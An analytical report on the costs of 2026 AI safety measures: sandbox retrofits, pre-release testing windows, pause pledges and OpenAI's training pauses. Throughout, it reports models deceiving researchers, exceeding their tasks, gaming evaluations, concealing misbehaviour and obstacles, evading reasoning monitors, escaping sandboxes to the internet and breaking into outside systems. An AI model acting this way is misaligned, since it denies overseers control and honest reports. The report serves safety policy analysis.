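After the July break-in, OpenAI had to secure research environments already in use. It stopped its frontier models from running on research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined each workload (a training run, evaluation or similar job) to decide whether it could resume.

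The new requirements were ordinary security engineering on a large scale. Code written by a model has to run in a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can access. Engineers separated risky workloads from the internet so that breaking into one service would not give access to it. They also removed vulnerable shared services, reduced standing access rights and began using models to attack the defences continuously. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

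The strictest rules applied to Astra. On August 7, OpenAI judged that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, and it halted internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. By August 18, engineers still had not moved a significant number of workloads to the new environments, partly because of the retrofit and partly because OpenAI had paused some training while it improved its monitoring and gathered more evidence of alignment.

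The same engineering work can cause very different delays. Suppose a company has 100 workloads to move and its engineers can move five a day. If it stops all of them on the first day, the last one resumes after 20 days, and the company loses 1,050 workload-days. If the workloads keep running until their turn comes, and each is offline for one day, it loses only 100.

The order in which workloads move also affects the delay. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, which gave up some capability research time to get safety research running again sooner. If 20 of the 100 workloads in the example are safety work and go first, the other 80 wait 12.5 days on average, compared with 8.5 days if the safety work goes last.

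OpenAI had reasons to start earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a runaway hacking incident. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the July break-in, so at least part of the solution existed. However, product safeguards cannot be used in every research environment, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of how well a model can hack.

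Starting earlier would probably still have caused some delays. The engineers who build sandboxes also maintain the systems that researchers use, and moving a running experiment can interrupt it. Some of what they built in the spring might have been too weak for Astra, whose abilities OpenAI understood only later. But most of these delays would have affected work that had time to spare, and the company could have reduced them by hiring more engineers. An earlier start would likely have avoided most of the delay from moving the workloads, though not the time OpenAI spent checking whether its models were aligned.

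The new environments also slow research for as long as they are in use, and an earlier start would not have prevented this. Researchers who once downloaded a software package in seconds may now need approval, and a failed experiment may be harder to diagnose when fewer people have access to the machine. If these delays add one day to every four weeks of research, they add about 13 days a year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now lists sandboxing during research as a regular part of its safety work, so an estimate should count these delays for as long as the controls remain in place.

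## Testing before release

Engineers can build a sandbox before the model exists, but the final danger tests require the model itself. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, gives the dates of one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26 and reported its first findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

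### Why testing takes calendar time

The first findings included a bad result. SecureBio had asked the model for help in getting genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The updated version refused every one. (Versions with OpenAI's full safeguards blocked the requests throughout, but attackers may get past a classifier, and a developer may switch it off for trusted users.)

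SecureBio's final report came 14 days after its first findings. More engineers might have sped up the fixes, and more machines the retests, but nobody can fix a fault before someone finds it. A schedule with only one round of tests assumes that the round won't reveal a fault that requires another. Suppose each round takes two weeks and has a 30% chance of revealing such a fault. Testing then takes 20 days on average, and in 9% of cases it takes six weeks or more.

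Finding the fault also takes time. Testers can't see everything a new model can do from their first request, so they try different instructions, tools and supporting software, a process called elicitation. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

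Extra staff would help, since different people can look for different dangers. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of staff whatever the length of the window, so a larger team might provide some of the benefit they expect from a longer window. Deeper access can also save time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers has to ask a question many times to learn how often the answer is dangerous. Seeing the probability of each possible next token as well can give a better estimate from fewer attempts. Sharing those probabilities is a security risk for the developer, because they can reveal details of how it built the model.

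Test results can be hard to interpret even when the testers have the right model. METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust. More computing would probably have produced more cheating on the same tasks. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, and those take people time to write.

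Trials with human participants are the hardest to speed up. To learn whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, testers can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary sources, then compare how far each gets. A developer can pay for more volunteers to work at the same time, but if the task includes growing cells for three weeks, 200 volunteers need as long as 20. Automation can't replace the volunteers, because the trial measures what people can do with the model's help. A developer in a hurry can run the trial on its previous model instead, but the result will probably underestimate how much the new model helps.

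Automated testing helps most with finding rare faults in ordinary work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. A test that large has a 99.5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and with enough machines the tasks can run at the same time. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also worries about who does the checking, because most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with minimal human supervision.

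### From six months to a few days

In August 2022, about seven months before it launched GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model. Testers had six months, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. A person familiar with the tests, cited by Windows Central, said that testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months. A one-week test of GPT-4 might well have missed them, though later testers know better what to look for and may need less time to find the same capabilities.

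By 2024, OpenAI was moving much faster. Windows Central describes a report that the company sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run its tests. Outside experts had been trying out snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks by then. Both accounts can be true because a snapshot from March differs from the model that OpenAI launched in May.

The April 2025 report *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* cites eight people who said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives o3 as an example. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. METR worked on o3 and a smaller model for about three weeks, so the report can't have been true of every tester.

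miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows that developers and evaluators have published, with help from an AI model and some checks by hand. The table below uses that collection, apart from the last two rows, which come from METR (2026) and SecureBio.

| Model | Date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
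| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days in OpenAI's account) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
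| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 working days to the final report |

Testing windows fell steeply before September 2024. Since then, they have ranged from a few days to about three weeks, without a clear trend. Developers often don't publish these figures, so the true pattern may be different. All the windows in the table are shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls appropriate for most evaluations.

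City AM and The Decoder link the shorter tests to pressure from competitors, while OpenAI attributes them to automation. Automation would shorten tests, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because several evaluators in 2026 could not finish in the time they had.

### What evaluators said about their time in 2026

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and a second on January 26, before the model's launch on February 5. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Mowshowitz objected that days were "not enough time" for outside testers, but guessed that a proper test would probably have supported the release.

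METR had two working weeks with Claude Opus 5.5 and called its evaluation preliminary. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR named a problem that a longer window would not solve. Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. A later model that misbehaves less might have become safer or might only have learned to hide better. METR thinks that nobody can settle this by testing a model just before release, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. (Some evaluators now have such access, as embedded staff.)

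SecureBio, by contrast, completed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in 15 working days. It had ready-made benchmarks for a fairly narrow question, and the most consequential fault appeared within four days. The same amount of time may therefore be enough to measure a model's knowledge of viruses but much too short to find out whether it deceives its developer.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had worked with the company before.

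### Government access and the June withdrawal

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set out a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because of what happened to Anthropic that month.

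Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26 with the government's approval. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days.

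The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on this kind of safeguard by moving people from other teams, but outsiders still found a gap within days.

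If testers had found the same gap before June 9, Anthropic could have trained the classifier before anyone depended on the model. A withdrawal interrupts customers who have already built the model into their work, and this one began without notice and lasted 19 days. A known 30-day wait would have been easier to plan for, though it might not have prevented the withdrawal.

OpenAI went through a version of the same process. Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* reports that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on June 26 and that the model went live on July 9. OpenAI may have spent some of the 13 days after clearance on its own preparations, so they don't measure how long the review delayed the company. Callahan doubts the review's value because a model that behaves differently when tested can pass and still cause trouble later.

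### What a 30-day window costs

In the 28-week plan with overlapping safeguard work, training ends after week 18 and the release comes after week 23. If government testers get the trained model as soon as training ends, their 30 days end shortly after week 22, and the release date doesn't change. But Anthropic has also promised the government early access to a model's safeguards, which in this plan are ready only after week 21. A 30-day test starting then would delay the release by about 16 days.

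If the full 30 days fall on the critical path, a company with Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 would lose about $410 million in profit, under the earlier assumptions about the next model. If every rival also waits 30 days, the loss is probably smaller, because the company keeps some customers who would otherwise have left for a rival's new model. Its lead over those rivals stays the same.

If only one developer waits, it may also lose customers permanently. The earlier figure of $12.5 billion for a month's delay when the race is tied is probably too high for a testing window that delays only the release, but it would be more relevant if the government also restricted internal use.

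Testing every new model doesn't lengthen the time between releases if work on the next model continues during the tests. A developer that releases a model every three months, and always tests for 30 days first, still releases one every three months. Its customers use models that are 30 days older than they would be without the tests.

Even a shared window can affect competitors unequally. Anthropic's promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The first model to reach a new level fits that description, but a rival's equally capable model finished two weeks later may not. If the leader waits 30 days and the rival doesn't wait, the rival releases 16 days earlier. Developers outside the United States may not wait either. If the closed developers alone had released 30 days later, Raschka's 93-day gap between the best closed and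 open-weight models would have shrunk to about two months.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra during a close race because of what its own tests had shown. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

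Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Persistence and unauthorised behaviour may be hard to separate, because a model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks but may also try to get around rules.

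OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, a gap of 17 to 47 days. This gap is at best a nominal delay. If GPT-6.2 is more capable than GPT-6.1 would have been, the delay in reaching OpenAI's present level of capability was shorter than the gap suggests. If OpenAI had always meant to release GPT-6.2 in mid-November, it skipped a product but delayed nothing after it. Part of any delay to GPT-6.2 may also have come from OpenAI's September training pause, which began the week before the cancellation.

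The lost revenue is equally uncertain. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and during the gap it also released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It therefore lost only the revenue that GPT-6.1 Astra would have added. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per input and output token than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI may have lowered the price either to win back lost customers or because its models had become cheaper to run.

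OpenAI stayed near the front in test scores. GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index in October. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. The model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, although Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November, behind Fable 5.2.

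These results make a large competitive loss unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of a few weeks. At the rate of progress on METR's chart, six weeks adds only about 3.3 points on a capabilities index, and different companies lead on different tests. The tests also don't measure how many customers chose a rival in October. Someone with OpenAI's records could compare customer numbers before and after the cancellation, and check when researchers began using each model. When researchers got access probably matters more for the race. OpenAI's staff lost little research time to the cancellation if they could use GPT-6.1 Astra under supervision.

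The gain in safety is just as hard to measure. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It more often left known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. After the gap, OpenAI had a model that seems no better aligned than the one it was already selling. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much safer than GPT-6.1 Astra, but confirming that would require results from the same tests for both models.

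### Signs that a window is too short

Outsiders rarely know how much time testers needed, but they can often see whether the testers examined the version that was released. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. Early users of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and confusing answers, and Keverenge reports that OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Those users were reviewing the product rather than testing its safety, and SecureBio had launch candidates 11 days before release. But after any late change, somebody has to rerun at least the most important safety tests.

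Documents can show the same kind of haste. OpenAI published GPT-6.2's system card on the day of the release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also came out on time, on September 3, but the company revised the section on alignment six days later. It explained which tests it had built after training, and added that finding no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 to clarify that some concerns applied to an earlier version of the safeguards. Such corrections are useful to readers, and a company that never makes any may not be checking. But they also suggest that the companies were still working out what their results meant when the models went on sale.

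A report can also be published late even when the testing was on time. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra but did not publish its findings until December 2, 15 days after the release. OpenAI could use the results in its launch decision, but customers and outside researchers had to wait for them.

The time between the last test and the launch may be the most useful sign, because it shows whether a bad result could still have changed the plan. SecureBio's first findings led to a fix and a retest that took 14 days. If the final report had described a second fault as serious as the first, OpenAI would have had four days to deal with it before the launch.

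## Pausing when a model reaches a danger threshold

A threshold pledge lets a company decide how to respond to a bad test result years in advance, rather than under pressure four days before a launch. The company names a dangerous ability, promises to test for it, and promises to stop work on any model found to have it until the right safeguards are ready. Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around such "if-then" commitments in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

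### From a test result to a stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out this level for Astra.

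OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

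The company had gone from suspicion to a firm conclusion in 25 days. A developer that waits for proof before stopping keeps working with a dangerous model during such a period, but stopping on suspicion will sometimes be unnecessary. Anthropic had the same problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

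Deciding when to end a pause also takes judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to decide whether that refusal rate was enough, together with monitoring and limited access to the most advanced abilities. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar, not imposing a fixed delay. That makes sense for safety, but it means nobody can budget for the length of a pause in advance.

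### Why an unknown length is harder to accept

The length of a pause depends on how much work the safeguards still need when a model crosses the threshold. Engineers may be able to put known security measures in place within weeks, but if the safeguards depend on unsolved research, such as establishing that a model isn't hiding its intentions, the pause may have no foreseeable end. Anthropic gives the example of SL5, a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls the standard "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until it meets SL5 may therefore be unable to resume without a government's help.

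The table below uses the logistic formula for a race between two developers to show how uncertainty alone affects the cost of a pause. It compares a certain two-month pause with an equal chance of no pause or a four-month pause, which also averages two months. The prize is $100 billion and k = 0.5 per month, the same invented values as before.

| Lead | Certain two-month pause | Equal chance of zero or four months |
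|---|---|---|
| None | $23.1 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 3 months | $19.5 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 6 months | $7.2 billion | $11.1 billion |

With a six-month lead, uncertainty about the pause's length raises the expected loss by about half, because a four-month pause would use up most of the lead. At a tie, uncertainty lowers the expected loss, because a developer that has already fallen three months behind loses only about half as much in the fourth month as it lost in the first. Expected winnings therefore don't explain why a developer in a very close race would resist an open-ended pledge.

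A pause of known length costs less partly because the developer can plan around it. A developer that knows it will wait two months can book other work for its machines, move staff to another project and tell its lenders when to expect revenue from the next model. If the pause could end any day, it has to keep people and machines ready. Suppose other work is worth 80% as much as the postponed work when the developer can plan for it, but only 40% when it can't. Thirty days of waiting would then cost a developer with the $20 billion cluster about $80 million if it can plan and $239 million if it can't.

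Under an open-ended pledge to pause, an indebted developer that could survive two months without its next model, but not six, has to plan for the six-month case even if it is unlikely. It could compare a known delay with its benefits before agreeing, but here it must agree before it knows how long the delay will last, so it has a strong reason to keep a way out.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

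Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need.

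Anthropic hoped that the pledge would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. This seems to have worked at ASL-3, where the prospect of a delay pushed the company to spend on engineering. It built its Constitutional Classifiers, activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and judged their cost to the company reasonable.

Anthropic did not expect the higher levels to go as well. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of its policy removed the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

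Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a pause by one developer may not reduce the total risk from AI, because that risk depends on every developer. If the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused company would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

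Anthropic also said in the announcement that the ambiguous tests gave it only a weak case when it asked other companies and governments to act, and that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold is an AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer who reaches it make a strong argument that even leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that threshold includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work and systematic alignment tests, but no guarantee about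 how safe such a model would be. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It has thus replaced a possible delay of unknown length with engineering, monitoring and reporting work, the amount of which it can largely control.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new plans. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless. Mowshowitz also relays the question of why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. In the discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

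Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. One reader recalled in a comment on the piece that, in almost every conversation they had had with Anthropic employees about the policy, the employees called it an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

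The written escape clause and the spoken assurances may both have existed, but the clause matters more for estimating cost. Suppose keeping a pledge would cost a company $20 billion once a model crosses the threshold, and the company has a one-in-ten chance of keeping it at that price. The pledge's expected cost from that point is then $2 billion. Outsiders have to discount the safety they expect from the pledge in the same way.

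Anthropic's argument about rivals is strongest for a long pause. A company that stays behind for a year may well lose customers, staff and access to the most capable models, all of which it needs for safety research. After a three-week pause, it would still have nearly all of them. Anthropic withdrew its whole promise to pause, including for short pauses, to which its argument hardly applies. It can still choose to pause, and it postponed a pretraining run in November.

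### What each company does if a rival goes ahead

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

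Anthropic's 2026 policy takes the opposite approach to OpenAI's, whose requirements apply unless a rival fails to take similar precautions. Anthropic's stricter commitments, listed in an appendix, are meant to apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations too. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, the policy's fourth revision in less than five months.

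Suppose three developers reach the same threshold. If they all have OpenAI's kind of clause, they all hold back until one releases a dangerous system, and then the other two may loosen their requirements. If they all have Anthropic's kind, each can wait for evidence about the other two, and perhaps nobody stops. A pause can begin more easily under OpenAI's approach, but Anthropic's protects a developer from pausing alone.

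OpenAI's clause gives less protection than it seems to, because it is triggered only when a rival releases a model. The rival can use that model for its own research for months before releasing it, so a developer that waited for the release would learn late that the rival had advanced.

OpenAI's statements on Astra in August and September do not mention using the clause. The clause may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework now that models are approaching abilities that were theoretical when it wrote the original.

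### OpenAI's three stops in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of the training for Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Smaller training runs, evaluations and other research continued, and Fortune adds that work on products for customers did too. The company used the time for security work and wider monitoring.

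OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the incident had made them more urgent. Astra's test results led to a further halt on August 7, when the company stopped any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security rules. Of the summer's events, this halt most resembled a threshold pledge in action, since OpenAI's framework had committed it to hold back development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards.

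OpenAI did not say how much money any of this cost. It wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought great cost and delays to frontier research. InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that a quarter of the engineers working on production systems temporarily stopped developing new features and worked on safety.

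OpenAI took longer to resume its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. On August 18, it was still holding the run back while smaller runs provided more evidence that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on August 28 but kept some small experimental runs on hold. If the hold on the largest run began with the two-week pause in late July, it lasted about five weeks. OpenAI acknowledged delays to parts of Astra's development and release but gave no separate figure for this run.

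GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the first days of September, less than a week after the large run restarted. That run was for later versions, so pausing it had little effect on the launch. Any setback from the pause would appear in the next models.

The third stop came after a model in training reached the internet on September 20 through a loophole in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with some internal use, for 11 days. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

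Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The pause lasted 11 days, but OpenAI didn't announce that it had resumed training until October 23, about four weeks after the first announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access.

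On November 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure. They were also arguing that careful companies need common rules so that they don't fall behind, and a large competitive loss supports that argument. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI lost, but it does show how the company wants others to see the pause.

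### What rivals did meanwhile

On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause in full, Anthropic maintained that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* contrasts OpenAI's decision with the promise Anthropic had withdrawn in February. Anthropic gave as its reason for withdrawing the promise that one developer might pause while others continued. This had now happened, since OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had continued.

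Other companies also had safety problems. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a similar case at Meta, where a model in development hacked an outside system because a testing company had set up the test incorrectly.

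OpenAI paused alone in August. By October, it was level with Anthropic at the top of Epoch AI's index. In November, Anthropic slowed down too, postponing its next pretraining run and holding back releases until it had better misuse filters. A comparison that assumes Anthropic kept moving at full speed therefore overstates how much OpenAI lost by pausing.

According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though he recognised that agreement could be difficult.

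### Did OpenAI show that delay is bearable?

OpenAI stopped important training twice within about two months and remained among the leading developers. It launched Astra between the two stops, and Astra tied for first place in October. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported Altman's view that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies.

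The rankings are weaker evidence about the effect of the September stop than they seem. Astra was already on sale when that stop began, so its October score can't reflect any harm from it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is a better test. Artificial Analysis ranked it second, but nobody knows where it would have ranked if training had continued. Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on the capabilities index that METR used to plot them. At that rate, a complete standstill of 25 days, the combined length of the two stops, would lower a model's score by about two points. A gap that small is hard to tell apart from ordinary differences between models.

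The loss was probably less than two points because neither stop was complete. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and its researchers could work on other problems. But in September, it may also have lost the work in the training run it abandoned.

Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, flat since September and almost a fifth below its own forecast. That implies a forecast of about $62 billion and a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month. The briefing mentions a lacklustre reception for GPT-6.2 and pressure from Anthropic. If the September stop made GPT-6.2 weaker, part of the shortfall could be a delay cost that appeared two months later, but that is a guess. OpenAI also had trouble serving its existing customers, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers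 to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing.

That shortage may even have made pausing cheaper, because OpenAI had customers waiting and could have used machines freed from training to serve them, if its software and contracts allowed it. The published accounts do not show whether it did so.

A pause can also keep researchers from leaving, a benefit that a comparison of models would not show. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. Suppose a pause delays a company by two weeks but prevents the departure of a research leader, which would have delayed it by three. The company comes out a week ahead. Nobody can check whether this happened at OpenAI, but an estimate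 that counts only lost training time leaves out any delay the pause prevented by keeping people from leaving.

This suggests that a leading company can bear a pause of a few weeks, at least when much of its other work continues and its rivals have problems too. It doesn't suggest the same about the open-ended pauses that worried Anthropic in February. OpenAI stopped until it had built stronger isolation and better monitoring, which its engineers already knew roughly how to build. If it had needed something like SL5 before resuming, the largest run might still be on hold.

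### Were the pauses repair time?

A less flattering account is that OpenAI spent the pauses on repairs it should have made earlier. Both pauses in reinforcement learning followed an incident, and much of the work during them was ordinary security engineering. On this view, a company that skips safeguards to save money or time loses more time adding them later, because the whole training run has to wait.

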